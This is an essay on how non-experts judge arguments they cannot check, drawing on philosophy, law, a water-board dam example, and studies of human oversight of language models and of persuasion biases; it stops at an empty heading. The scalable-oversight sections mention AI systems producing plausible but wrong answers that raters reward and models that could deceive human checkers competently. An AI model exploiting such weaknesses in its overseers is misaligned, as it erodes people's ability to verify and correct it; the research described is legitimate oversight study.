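# Judging arguments in fields the judge does not understand

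## Ruling on an argument one cannot check

People regularly have to decide between arguments about subjects they have never studied. Jurors hear two pathologists disagree about a cause of death, and a patient gets opposite advice from two surgeons. People in this position lack domain knowledge, meaning the facts, concepts and trained habits of judgment that specialists in a field share. A lay judge is anyone who must rule on a matter outside their own field, including a courtroom judge when the dispute concerns toxicology.

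The task looks impossible because it seems circular. A lay judge turns to experts because she does not know the field. When they disagree, she has to work out which of them is right, and the obvious way to do that requires the knowledge she lacks.

### Plato's doctor and Hand's jury

Plato's *Charmides* (translated by W. R. M. Lamb, 1927) contains an early statement of the problem. Critias, trying to define temperance with Socrates, proposes that it is a "science of science", or a knowledge of knowledge itself, which would let a person see what he and others know and do not know. Socrates grants for the sake of argument that such a thing could exist, then asks whether it would help anyone tell a real doctor from an impostor.

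In Plato's Charmides, Socrates thinks that a general science of knowledge would not enable someone to tell a real doctor from an impostor. A person who had only this science could establish, at most, that the doctor knows something. To establish that he knows medicine, the examiner has to find out whether what he says about health and disease is true and whether his treatments are right. Only another doctor could do that, and in general craftsmen can recognise only those who share their craft. Plato may have intended a joke at Critias's expense, because Critias passes Socrates off as a doctor early in the dialogue, and by this argument Critias could not have known whether he was lying.

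Socrates also says that people who cannot tell who knows what lose the chance to leave each matter to those who understand it and so live without error. The difficulty therefore extends beyond following a doctor's reasoning, because a patient who wants to leave the decision to a doctor must first be able to identify one.

However, Socrates considers what the doctor says and does but overlooks what happens to the patients. Someone with no medical knowledge can notice who recovers, although she would need to see a fair number of patients and have some way of allowing for those who would have recovered anyway.

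The best-known legal version of this problem is from 1901, when Learned Hand, later a celebrated American federal judge, published an article on expert testimony in the *Harvard Law Review*. Hans and Saks (2018), in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*, quote its central question: how can a jury decide between two statements "each founded upon an experience confessedly foreign in kind to their own"? Hand added that courts need experts only because jurors are incompetent for that task. Earlier courts seem to have picked jurors with experience of the matter in dispute, or asked skilled people for advice that the court could accept or reject. Calling experts as witnesses before a lay jury came later, and Hand considered it an anomaly that history explained but did not justify. In a court opinion ten years after the article, he was still complaining that the law continued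 to "blunder along" without impartial scientific help.

The rules of evidence partly cause the paradox. As Hans and Saks point out, the common law let experts testify only on matters beyond the average juror's understanding, so jurors heard experts on the questions where they were least able to check the testimony. Giving the question to a judge instead does not help. Hans and Saks quote a federal appeals judge who in 1995 described himself and his colleagues as "largely untrained in science and certainly no match for any of the witnesses". *Embracing Deference* (2023), by Cheng, Currier and Hampton, extends the point to trials without a jury, administrative hearings and legal systems that have no juries.

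### Two routes and two gaps

Suppose a water board must vote next month on whether to spend its repair money on its dam's spillway, the concrete channel that carries surplus water past the dam when the reservoir is full. One board member, who has no engineering training, has reports from two engineers. Both found fine cracks in the channel floor and saw water trickling from the drains underneath. One says the spillway is sound because the cracks are shallow and the trickle shows that the drains are working. The other says it is unsafe because water is getting in through the cracks, and during a flood the pressure under the floor could lift a slab.

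The judge can weigh the argument, which means deciding by examining the reasons each engineer gives. She can look for contradictions, or notice that one engineer never answers the other's main point. She can also defer, which means accepting an engineer's answer because of his experience or reputation. He may be a specialist who has worked on dams for thirty years, or the person the state's dam inspectors call when they are in doubt.

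Plato's argument applies most directly to weighing. Deferring requires evidence about the speaker, which a person can often get without learning the subject. Alvin Goldman gives two examples in *Experts* (2001). In the first, a stranger states a sophisticated mathematical proposition that the listener has never considered. The listener has much better grounds for believing it if the stranger turns out to be a mathematics professor than if he is a nine-year-old. In the second, someone sitting in a parked car with her eyes closed hears a voice nearby describing the passing traffic. She has some reason to believe the voice until she opens her eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. Goldman uses cases like these to argue against the philosopher John Hardwig, who held that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind.

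Deferring is much harder when experts disagree. Some philosophers, including Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, hold that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason not to. That may be right about ordinary conversation, but the board member cannot believe both engineers, so she needs evidence that favours one over the other. Goldman thinks a layperson can sometimes find such evidence, and examines several kinds. Saks (2023) is less hopeful about court, where, he writes, "Falling back on 'credibility' is more of an illusion than a solution."

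How hard it is for her to judge also depends on what she lacks. An information gap is a missing fact that somebody could show her or quote to her. Suppose one engineer writes that nobody has cleaned the drains for twenty years, and the other that a contractor cleaned them last spring. She can ask for the maintenance log and read it without knowing any engineering. Goldman's comparison with eyewitnesses is similar. A juror who did not see a crime can still learn whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is.

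A knowledge gap is a lack of the concepts and experience needed to see what a fact implies. For example, both engineers report the trickle from the drains, and she could drive out and watch it for an afternoon, but she still would not know whether it was a good sign or a bad one.

Goldman's account of expertise helps explain why a knowledge gap is so much harder to close than an information gap. He defines an expert as someone who holds many more true beliefs about a field than most people do and can use them to reach true answers to new questions. An engineer can read facts aloud to the board, but he cannot pass on that ability in an evening. The line between the gaps is not perfectly sharp, since a patient engineer might teach the board member enough about water pressure to follow this one dispute. There is probably no general rule for how far such teaching can go in the time a board or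 a jury has. Still, a procedure that is good at bringing out facts may close an information gap and leave a knowledge gap about as wide as it was.

### Three grades of difficulty

Judging an argument one cannot check is easiest when the answer will come out later. A surgeon says that a lump is harmless, another disagrees, and a laboratory examines it the following week. The patient has to choose before the result arrives, so her choice is no better informed than any other lay judge's. But she or the hospital can record which surgeon was right, and after enough cases that record gives even someone who knows nothing about surgery a reason to trust one over the other. Confirmation can be partial. Ten dry years without damage give the board almost no evidence that the spillway is sound, but a slab lifting in the first big flood settles the question.

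Arguments are harder to judge when experts disagree and nothing will settle the matter soon. Dillon (2018), in *Expertise on Trial*, gives an example adapted slightly from *General Electric v. Joiner*, a case the US Supreme Court decided in 1997. Bob, a 37-year-old chain smoker with a family history of lung cancer, now has the disease himself. He worked for 18 years as a municipal electrician, in regular contact with PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals used in transformers, and he blames them for his cancer. Most scientists do not believe that PCBs cause lung cancer in people, but Bob finds two tenured professors of medicine, both nationally recognised in toxicology, who consider his claim plausible. They cite studies that found an association between PCBs and cancer in laboratory mice, and others that reinterpreted earlier epidemiological data. Dillon then asks the reader to imagine two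 equally qualified doctors who have read the same studies and reached the opposite conclusion.

The example isolates the judge's lack of knowledge. All four doctors have the same studies, so nobody is holding back a document that would decide the case. Their credentials also match, which removes the most obvious reason to defer to one side, though a lay judge might still reasonably rely on what most other scientists think. According to Dillon, most scholars who have studied the question conclude that judges and jurors cannot work out the scientific truth from such testimony and fall back on heuristics and stereotypes. He thinks these scholars have asked for the impossible, since no individual can be an expert in every science that comes before a court, and he would have the court as an institution supply the expertise.

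In the hardest cases, no human has the expertise to judge the argument. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, distinguish two ways this could happen. A question might require more specialisms than any one person has or, if AI becomes advanced enough, deeper expertise than any human has. A committee might cope with the first kind of question, but even a committee of the best specialists would be lay judges of the second.

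To extend the invented case, suppose an AI system recommended a new schedule of water releases for every dam in a river basin, for reasons that hydrologists, engineers and ecologists could not follow even by working together. Finding a better engineer would no longer solve the board member's problem. No one could tell whether the schedule was safe, except possibly the system that proposed it.

A judge who cannot assess a choice may still be able to find out how it turned out. Programs already play Go better than any human, so no human is competent to judge some of their moves, but the game still ends with a winner. A decision about a river basin has no such quick and harmless result. The cases that worry AI researchers most combine a lack of human expertise with consequences that arrive late or cannot be undone.

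### Measuring lay judges, and training AI on their verdicts

To score the verdicts of lay judges, an experimenter needs ground truth, meaning a correct answer known independently of the judge. Experiments therefore have to use questions with known answers, though much of the interest lies in questions whose answers are unknown.

Two procedures are common in this work. In a debate, two advocates defend opposite answers and a judge picks the winner, as if both engineers argued in front of the board member for her vote. In a consultancy, one advocate argues for a single answer, which may be right or wrong, and the judge may question him. The board member would then hear only one of the engineers, without knowing whether it was the mistaken one. Researchers use consultancy mainly as a comparison, to measure how much difference an opponent makes.

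Besides counting correct verdicts, experimenters look at calibration, the match between how confident a judge is and how often she is right. If she reports being 80 per cent sure on each of a hundred rulings, about eighty should be correct. A judge can be perfectly calibrated without knowing the answers, for example by tossing a coin every time and reporting 50 per cent confidence. Calibration is still useful, because a judge who can tell when she is likely to be wrong may be able to postpone the decision or ask for help.

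AI developers now depend on lay judges to train their systems, a use that Plato and Hand did not have to consider. In the method that Irving and Askell describe, people answer many questions about whether one action or outcome is better than another. The developers train a model on these answers to predict what people would prefer, then optimise the AI system to score well according to that model. The method works only as far as people answer correctly, and Irving and Askell list several reasons why they may not. One is missing domain knowledge. Judging whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice, for instance, may require detailed knowledge of both medicine and law, and a rater who has neither can only record which answer seemed better.

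A jury that believes the wrong toxicologist gets one case wrong, but a rater's mistake goes into the data that shape how the system answers other people. Optimisation makes this worse because it rewards any answer that raters like, including wrong answers whose faults they cannot see. Irving and Askell expected systems to produce plausible answers that are wrong in ways that are not obvious, even where an AI is better than people only in a limited domain. They stressed that this need not involve any intent to deceive. A system trained on human judgments might have no notion of truth apart from what people say is best. Research on scalable oversight tries to address this by finding ways for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, and debate is one of its main proposals.

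## Whether to weigh the argument or rely on the source

Teachers usually tell students to examine the reasons for a claim and make up their own minds. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, defended relying on other people instead. He listed things he believed without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer, that his irregular heartbeat was a premature ventricular contraction, and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding. He thought it rational to take such beliefs from people better placed to know.

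He could have gathered some of the evidence himself. But as Almassi (2007) restates the point in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, the world is too large, and one person's time and intellect too limited, to do this for everything. Almassi accepts that people depend on experts and rejects only Hardwig's claim that the person who relies on an expert has no evidence. Goldman's example of the mathematics professor is a reason to side with Almassi. If an expert's word is evidence, a lay judge can compare its strength with that of the evidence she would get from reading the argument.

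### Huemer's case against working it out oneself

Huemer (2005), in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, compared weighing an argument with relying on its source and concluded that weighing the argument usually does worse. He considers an ordinary person who wants a true belief about a public controversy such as gun control, but would rather have no belief than a false one. She could adopt the view of most experts, which he calls credulity, suspend judgment, or assess the evidence on its merits, as textbooks recommend, giving no weight to who endorses it.

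Someone who can use only one of two instruments for detecting a property will choose one that is right 80 per cent of the time over one that is right 60 per cent of the time. Huemer thinks the choice stays the same when the less reliable instrument is the person's own judgment. Where the experts agree, a person who works through the evidence may come to agree with them, in which case she has gained nothing. If she disagrees, she is probably wrong, since they know more and have spent more time on the question. If she cannot decide, she has probably passed up a true belief. Where the experts are divided, he recommends suspending judgment, because she probably can't settle a question that people who studied it for years could not.

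A juror or the member of the water board cannot always take that last piece of advice. The board has to vote next month. In court, the burden of proof is a partial substitute, since a juror who remains in doubt can find against the side that had to prove its case, but that verdict does not establish who was right.

Huemer also asks what a professor should do when a sincere undergraduate who has passed a critical thinking course says he has studied a disputed question in moral philosophy and found the answer. Few professors would adopt the student's conclusion for that reason. But if they do not trust critical thinking when the student does it, it is odd that they advise him to trust it.

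Huemer argues against a compromise in which the lay judge collects the experts' opinions and adds her own as one more. Her opinion deserves less weight than a typical expert's, he says, and people tend to give their own impressions too much weight. The small gain in information would not be worth the risk that she does the same.

Philosophers have objected to Huemer on several grounds. Ritola (2012), in *Critical Thinking is Epistemically Responsible*, argues that reasonable credulity already requires critical thinking, so the two policies are less separate than Huemer suggests. Vaidya, in *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, objects that Huemer values critical thinking only for its reliability, and instead ties its value to forming a "critical identity". That may be a good reason to teach critical thinking, but a defendant presumably cares more about whether the jury reaches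 the right verdict.

Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, argues that people who serve as experts should ideally judge for themselves. Huemer's policy seems to need such experts. If fifty engineers call a spillway sound but forty-nine of them are repeating the fiftieth, the board has only one independent opinion to rely on.

### How much a convincing argument should move a lay judge

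Huemer does not measure how unreliable a lay person's judgment is. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, first posted in 2013, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) describes discovering how unreliable his own was. When he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and it seemed obviously correct. Then the rebuttals seemed obviously correct, and so did the replies to the rebuttals, for several more rounds.

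Scott Alexander stopped believing Immanuel Velikovsky's pseudohistory after he read other cranks. Several were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories were incompatible. Noah's Flood could not be a memory both of the fall of Atlantis and of a change in the Earth's orbit. All of these arguments had convinced him and at least some had to be false, so he concluded that "I am obviously just gullible in the field of ancient history". He now accepts what professors of archaeology believe and refuses to let a clever argument in that field change his mind. He found out that he was a poor judge of ancient history without learning more of it. A lay judge in another field could try the same test by reading several incompatible theories and noticing whether each one seems convincing.

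Alexander adds that his refusal is the correct Bayesian response. If false arguments convince him as often as true ones, being convinced is not evidence that an argument is true, and he should keep the probability he started with.

Most lay judges are probably only slightly more likely to be convinced by an argument for a true claim than by one for a false claim. Suppose a claim starts with a 5 per cent chance of being true, and a lay judge finds 80 per cent of the arguments for true claims convincing and 70 per cent of the arguments for false ones. Out of 1,000 such claims, 50 are true and 950 are false. She is convinced by the arguments for 40 of the true claims and 665 of the false ones. Only about 5.7 per cent of the claims she finds convincing are therefore true, so a convincing argument should barely change her estimate.

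Now suppose an expert finds 90 per cent of the true arguments convincing and 10 per cent of the false ones. She accepts 45 of the 50 true claims and 95 of the 950 false ones, and 45 out of 140 is about 32 per cent. The claim is still more likely false than true, because it was so improbable at the start, but it is now worth investigating. In general, with odds meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false,

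odds after being convinced = odds before × (share of true arguments that convince ÷ share of false arguments that convince)

The last factor is 9 for the expert and about 1.14 for the lay judge. Becoming harder to convince helps the lay judge only if it reduces her acceptance of false arguments by a larger proportion than her acceptance of true ones. A judge who accepted only 20 per cent of true arguments and 2 per cent of false ones would have a factor of 10, slightly better than the expert's.

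These percentages are invented, but the rate for false arguments could easily be high when the speaker has picked the argument because it is persuasive.

*Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky, 2007) seems to recommend the opposite of Alexander's policy. In its example, Arthur hears one surprising statement about rocks from a famous geologist and another from a teenage delinquent. Neither gives reasons, and Arthur sensibly thinks the first statement is 90 per cent likely to be true and the second 10 per cent. He also hears two surprising statements about physics, one from a speaker who gives a detailed explanation with references and the other from a speaker whose argument depends on several leaps of faith.

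Yudkowsky argues that a speaker's credentials add little once a judge fully understands the argument, while the argument still adds much for a judge who knows only the credentials. In probability theory, one fact screens off another when knowing the first makes the second uninformative about a question. For example, a person looking at a wet street learns nothing more about whether it is wet from the weather forecast. Credentials are useful because people who have them tend to have good arguments, so a judge who can see how good the argument is no longer needs them.

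This requires that Arthur can tell a good argument from a bad one. If he reads a geological argument exactly as a geologist would, the geologist's opinion adds nothing to his own. For the lay judge in the example above, the argument screens off very little of the expert's opinion. Her own reading brought the probability of the claim to 5.7 per cent. Learning that the expert also found the argument convincing would raise it to about 35 per cent, provided that she and the expert make their mistakes independently.

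The same calculation supports Huemer against the compromise. If a lay judge starts from the expert's verdict and then adds their own reading, the claim's probability rises only from 32 to 35 per cent. The real increase is probably smaller, because whatever misled the expert about an argument may well mislead the lay judge too.

Alexander and Yudkowsky therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, since they have different readers in mind. Alexander still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, but not on notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He also admits that his policy protects whatever a person already believes, and that in some circles "astrology doesn't work" is the claim that sounds strange. He thinks that people who never learn to ignore arguments are more likely to end up as Velikovskians, but that only they can discover that something everyone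 accepts is wrong.

### When it pays to overrule a source

In practice a lay judge often starts with a source's answer and has to decide whether to let it stand. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the source is right with probability *p*. The judge overturns some share *w* of the source's wrong answers, which helps, and some share *r* of its right answers, which hurts. She ends up right with probability

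*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*w*

A judge who always defers to a source is right with probability *p*, the probability that the source is right. If she instead overturns a fraction *w* of its wrong answers and a fraction *r* of its right ones, she does better than by deferring only if (1 − *p*)*w* > *pr*, or *w*/*r* > *p*/(1 − *p*). She must therefore overturn wrong answers at more than 3 times the rate of right ones if the source is right 75 per cent of the time, and at more than 19 times the rate if it is right 95 per cent of the time.

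A judge who overturns 40 per cent of wrong answers and 20 per cent of right ones has some ability to tell them apart.

| How often the source is right | How many times as often she must overturn wrong answers as right ones | How often she is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 60% |
| 75% | 3 | 70% |
| 90% | 9 | 76% |
| 95% | 19 | 78% |
| 99% | 99 | about 80% |

She does better than a source that is no more accurate than a coin toss, but worse than every other source in the table. Her score rises as the source gets better, so she might well believe that her checking works, but her score would rise faster if she deferred.

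The rule treats all mistakes as equally serious, but often they are not. A dam failure is far worse than an unnecessary repair, so the board could reasonably accept weaker grounds for overruling an engineer who calls the spillway sound than for overruling one who calls it unsafe.

### People checking an AI's answers

An early experiment suggested that people could easily do better than this rule. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues (2022) had people answer difficult multiple-choice questions while talking to a language model. These participants did better than either people alone or the model alone. They reported cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts, which Bowman and colleagues suggested contributed to their success.

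Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, re-examined the transcripts and found a less encouraging explanation for part of the result. On factual questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, and those who answered incorrectly had sent 5.6. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Each additional message was associated with 7 per cent lower odds of a correct answer in the first set of transcripts and 15 per cent lower odds in the second. This suggests that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise took the model's word. It does not show that questioning the model did harm, because conversations may have been longer on harder questions.

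People who answer the questions they know and take a model's answers on the rest can score higher than they or the model would alone, without judging any arguments. If someone knows the answers to 20 questions out of 100, and a model gets 70 per cent right on any group of them, the pair will score 76. With a model that gets 95 per cent right, the pair will score 96, one point more than the model. The advantage comes from what the person knows and shrinks as the model gets more of those same questions right.

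In their other test, Bowman and colleagues asked people questions about long stories without giving them enough time to read the stories. Recchia and colleagues found no link there between the length of the conversation and the result, and prior knowledge could hardly have helped. The gain may have come from something else, perhaps from the person and the model having different skills.

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with subjects that most people know very little about: contract law, evidence law, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four questions with two possible answers. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had already answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants knew that the assistant was usually right but not always. They gave a first answer, talked to GPT-3.5 for as long as they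 liked without using the internet, and then gave a final answer.

Their first answers were right 55 per cent of the time, a little better than guessing, and their final answers were right 71 per cent of the time. They would have scored 75 per cent if they had adopted GPT-3.5's original answers.

Participants correctly answered 72 (37.5 per cent) of the 192 questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong. Their overall score implies that they missed about 18 per cent of the questions it had got right. They therefore rejected its wrong answers about twice as often as its right ones, but by the overruling rule they needed to reject them more than three times as often.

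Even that slightly overstates how well participants did, because in 20 of the 72 conversations GPT-3.5 switched to the right answer by itself. In 40 others, participants came closer to weighing the argument, either by catching the model in a contradiction or by piecing the answer together from several replies. Recchia and colleagues doubt that this skill would work on a model that made consistent errors or deceived competently.

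Half of the participants first read arguments that GPT-3.5 had written for both answers. They scored 73 per cent, and the other half scored 69 per cent. Only the second group did significantly worse than GPT-3.5 alone, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved. The arguments did help on the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. On a standard score for probability estimates, the people who had not seen the arguments did better, probably because they relied more on a source that was usually right.

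Participants in the first experiment had little chance to judge the answers well, because they had seven minutes per question and nothing to check against. For the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers who had done a trial version of the task, and gave each of them 48 questions over several weeks. Participants read an answer written by GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model that was right 75 per cent of the time on this set, then searched the web for about twenty minutes per question without AI tools. Half also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

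People with the list scored 73 per cent and people without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that is not significant. After roughly sixteen hours of research each, they scored no better than if they had copied GPT-4's answers. In the first wave of 67 people, those with the list did slightly worse. The researchers then offered a second wave 15 dollars for every correct answer, and the two groups scored about the same.

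Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. When they found nothing against it, many took that as confirmation. One wrote about a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The list was part of the problem, since specialists judged only 39 per cent of its points likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

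Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73 per cent. Two of them scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored 50 and 58. This is weak evidence because the group was small and not randomly assigned, but it is possible that seeing GPT-4's answer first held the better researchers back.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) warn in *Confirmation Bias*, the shorter conference version, that these results cover two simple procedures and give little evidence about the prospects of scalable oversight in general. Expert judges, or procedures with more back and forth, might do better.

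Older research on people working with AI fits the overruling rule fairly well. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with an AI system did significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone, although the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear effect. Combinations did worse on decisions and better on creating content. They usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, but beat both when the people were better. A person who knows more than the system can recognise which of its answers to reject, and a weaker system also gives more wrong answers to reject.

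### When weighing still wins

A judge may know something that the source does not. The economist David Friedman accepts that a climatologist can forecast temperature better than he can. But the effect of warming on human welfare depends partly on economics, which he has studied and the climatologist probably has not. Policy questions nearly always involve several fields, so an expert's authority rarely covers the whole recommendation.

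The water board might be in the same position even if no one on it has a second profession. One engineer believes that a contractor cleaned the drains last spring. If a board member watched the work and remembers that the contractor stopped halfway, she has good reason to doubt any part of the engineer's conclusion that depends on clean drains, even if she knows less about spillways than he does.

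People outside a field can also recognize some bad arguments. Friedman's example is a writer who points out that American states with the death penalty have more murders, and concludes that the penalty does not deter murder. Anyone can see that high murder rates may have led states to adopt the penalty, and a writer who never mentions this possibility is careless or dishonest. A reader then has grounds to discount the writer, but still doesn't know whether the death penalty deters murder.

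The source may also have a motive to mislead, or at least a reason to prefer one answer. An engineer who is right 95 per cent of the time might be right only 60 per cent of the time when his firm would win the repair contract. To do better than relying on him, the judge would then need to overturn his wrong answers only 1.5 times as often as his right ones, instead of 19 times as often. The judge in the table, who overturns wrong answers twice as often as right ones, would be right 64 per cent of the time, compared with his 60 per cent.

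Experiments that compare debate with consultancy usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, which lowers the required ratio to one. A judge who always defers to such a consultant is right 50 per cent of the time, so any ability to tell right answers from wrong ones looks like an improvement. Recchia and colleagues argue that a fairer comparison lets the consultant give the answer it would otherwise give, and they know of no published test in which a procedure with human judges has outperformed a leading model consulted in that way.

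Huemer grants that bias can reverse his conclusion, and cites an argument that intelligence can make bias worse by helping people rationalise. But he says the lay judge needs a reason, beyond the mere possibility of bias, to think that experts are more biased than she is or have not seriously tried to assess the evidence. Friedman thinks such reasons are common on controversial questions, where an academic who reaches the unpopular conclusion can lose friends or miss out on promotion. He adds that if everyone deferred to experts, partisans would have more to gain from controlling who counts as one, for example by deciding whose work to fund or publish.

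In an exchange under Friedman's essay, Huemer largely agreed with him about people as knowledgeable as Friedman, but said there were very few of them. A lay judge still has to work out whether she is one of them, and Huemer's warning about how people rate their impressions applies to that question too.

A motive to mislead also makes an argument harder to weigh. An engineer who wants the repair contract chooses which cracks to photograph and which measurements to leave out of his report, so the board member is reading an argument designed to mislead her. She has good reason to stop deferring to him, but her own reading of his report may be no more reliable than before. She would probably do better to look for an engineer with nothing to gain, or one who would profit from proving the first one wrong.

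## What misleads a judge who lacks the knowledge

To weigh an argument, a judge has to test its premises, notice what the speaker left out, decide how much each true point matters, and tell whether a reply answers an objection or avoids it. Specialists do these things largely out of habit, but the board member with two reports on the spillway can do each only in part.

### What the missing knowledge takes away

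The engineer who calls the spillway sound relies on two premises: that the cracks are shallow, and that the trickle from the drains shows they are working. The board member can ask how he measured the cracks, but she does not know whether his method misses cracks that run deeper out of sight, or whether a shallow crack can let in enough water to matter. The claim about the drains is harder to test because it sounds like an observation but is an engineering judgment. A trickle might come from drains that work well or from drains that are half blocked. An engineer would probably compare the flow with the flow in earlier years and while the spillway is running.

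She also has trouble noticing omissions. Suppose steel bars anchor the floor slabs to the rock below, and the first engineer never mentions them. Another dam engineer would ask about the anchors, because slabs with rusted anchors lift more easily. The board member doesn't know what such a report should contain, so a report that omits the anchors looks as complete to her as one that covers them. She can ask the engineer whether he has left anything out, but then she depends on his honesty and competence.

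Even when every point in a report is true, the board member has to decide how much each one matters. The engineer who calls the spillway unsafe might add that one slab is two centimetres thinner than the drawings show, that a contractor sealed the joints with the wrong material, and that the cracks have lengthened in the past five years. A specialist might dismiss the first two points and worry about the third. The board member can confirm all three against the records and still not know whether she has one reason to worry or three.

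Finally, she has to tell a rebuttal from an evasion. She would notice if the first engineer ignored an objection, but an evasion can sound like an answer. The second engineer objects that water under the floor could lift a slab during a flood. The first might reply that the drains can remove water faster than the cracks let it in, which answers the objection if true. Or he might reply that the spillway carried a flood twenty years ago without damage. She may think to ask whether the cracks are newer than that flood. She is less likely to know whether the pressure under the floor depends more on the water's depth or its speed, and so whether the old flood was a fair test.

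The second engineer can make up for some of this. If he points out that the first report ignores the anchors, he turns a knowledge gap into an information gap, which the board can fill by asking for the anchor records. But the board must then decide how much the anchors matter and whether the first engineer's explanation for leaving them out is good.

A judge who cannot do these things usually still finds one side more convincing. Psychologists have studied several signs that produce this impression.

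### Plain writing

Readers tend to believe a claim more readily when the text supporting it is easy to understand. Psychologists call this the easiness effect, and Lisa Scharrer and her colleagues have done much of the research on it. In a 2012 experiment, they gave non-experts arguments for causal claims about medical issues, written either with many technical terms or with everyday words in their place. The medical questions were equally complex in both versions, so judging the claims reliably required expertise either way. Readers of the easy versions agreed more with the claims, were more confident in their own judgment, and were less interested in consulting an expert.

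Scharrer's group later repeated the test with real articles. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, 73 Germans read about a hypothetical friend with a health problem who wanted to know whether a claim was true, for example that eating chillies lowers blood pressure. They then read an unaltered published article on the subject. Those who read a popular article were more willing to decide for themselves, and less keen to ask a specialist, than those who read an article written for experts.

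A clear report can make a lay judge more likely to believe it and less likely to ask someone else, and the second effect is probably worse. A board member who finds one report pleasantly clear may decide not to hire a third engineer, although the report's clarity has no bearing on whether the slab will lift.

The effect has been hard to reduce. Scharrer's group tried telling readers that a topic was complex or controversial, attributing the text to a source with little credibility, and attaching a warning, but these measures at most weakened it. In *A new dimension of simplified science communication* (2025), psychologists at the University of Cologne showed 179 people four animated videos about scientific studies, either in plain language or in the style of a scientific abstract. Viewers of the plain versions found the studies more credible and felt better able to evaluate them. Showing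 some participants a video designed to counter the bias beforehand made no difference.

In a 2021 experiment by Scharrer's group, however, the effect appeared only when a text agreed with what readers already believed. *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* describes a survey of 1,192 people that did not reproduce the harmful effects of plain wording, although readers rated the author's integrity and benevolence higher when there was less jargon. Lay readers also trust texts that look scientific. Eva Thomm and Rainer Bromme found in 2011 that references and details about methods made a text more credible to them. Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues, in *Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries*, varied both ease and scientific style in short summaries for 1,467 lay readers and found that style had the larger effect.

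### Technical detail that explains nothing

In 2008 the psychologist Deena Weisberg and her colleagues tested whether irrelevant science makes a bad explanation more satisfying. They wrote short accounts of 18 psychological findings. One concerned the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view. The bad explanation, that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, only restated the finding. Some participants also read that brain scans link the curse to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge, which sounds like a cause but adds nothing to either explanation.

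All three groups in the study (81 novices, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 experts) preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of the bad explanations. It did not do this for the experts, who liked the good explanations less when it was added.

Replications have supported part of this. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) first reports ratings from 887 biology and biochemistry students at Göttingen, who each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely changed that of the bad one, from −0.04 to 0.07. Results varied so much between year groups that a clear pattern emerged only after about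 400 ratings.

Their online study used all 18 findings and had 430 participants, from people without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. People with little expertise rated explanations higher when they included irrelevant neuroscience, and this effect shrank as expertise increased. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, expertise did not significantly widen the gap between the ratings of good and bad explanations. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, and even some experienced academics gave high marks to explanations that only repeated the result. The researchers had hoped for 1,000 participants, so the study may have been too small to detect a modest benefit from expertise.

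Adding irrelevant neuroscience to an explanation makes people rate it more favorably. Bennett and McLaughlin pooled 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants and found that this effect is mild but reliable. It was stronger on ratings of satisfaction or understanding than on ratings of convincingness or mock jurors' verdicts. Irrelevant neuroscience may therefore increase a judge's satisfaction with an explanation more than it affects the ruling.

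An earlier claim that brain images are persuasive in themselves has held up badly. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) lists several studies that failed to find the effect. In one experiment, adding an image to explanations that already contained irrelevant neuroscience made no further difference.

Weisberg's group has found a similar preference for irrelevant detail from more fundamental sciences in several fields beyond neuroscience. People also tend to prefer explanations that are longer, cite more causes, or give the phenomenon an empty label, according to *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*. An engineer who tells the board that the trickle is "normal drain discharge" has named it without explaining it.

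Technical words made Scharrer's medical arguments less convincing but made Weisberg's explanations more satisfying. This may be because Weisberg added a technical clause to a text that anyone could follow, while Scharrer's difficult versions made the argument itself hard to follow. If so, the report most likely to persuade a lay board would combine simple reasoning with a few impressive but unnecessary details.

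### Overrated understanding and unrecognised skill

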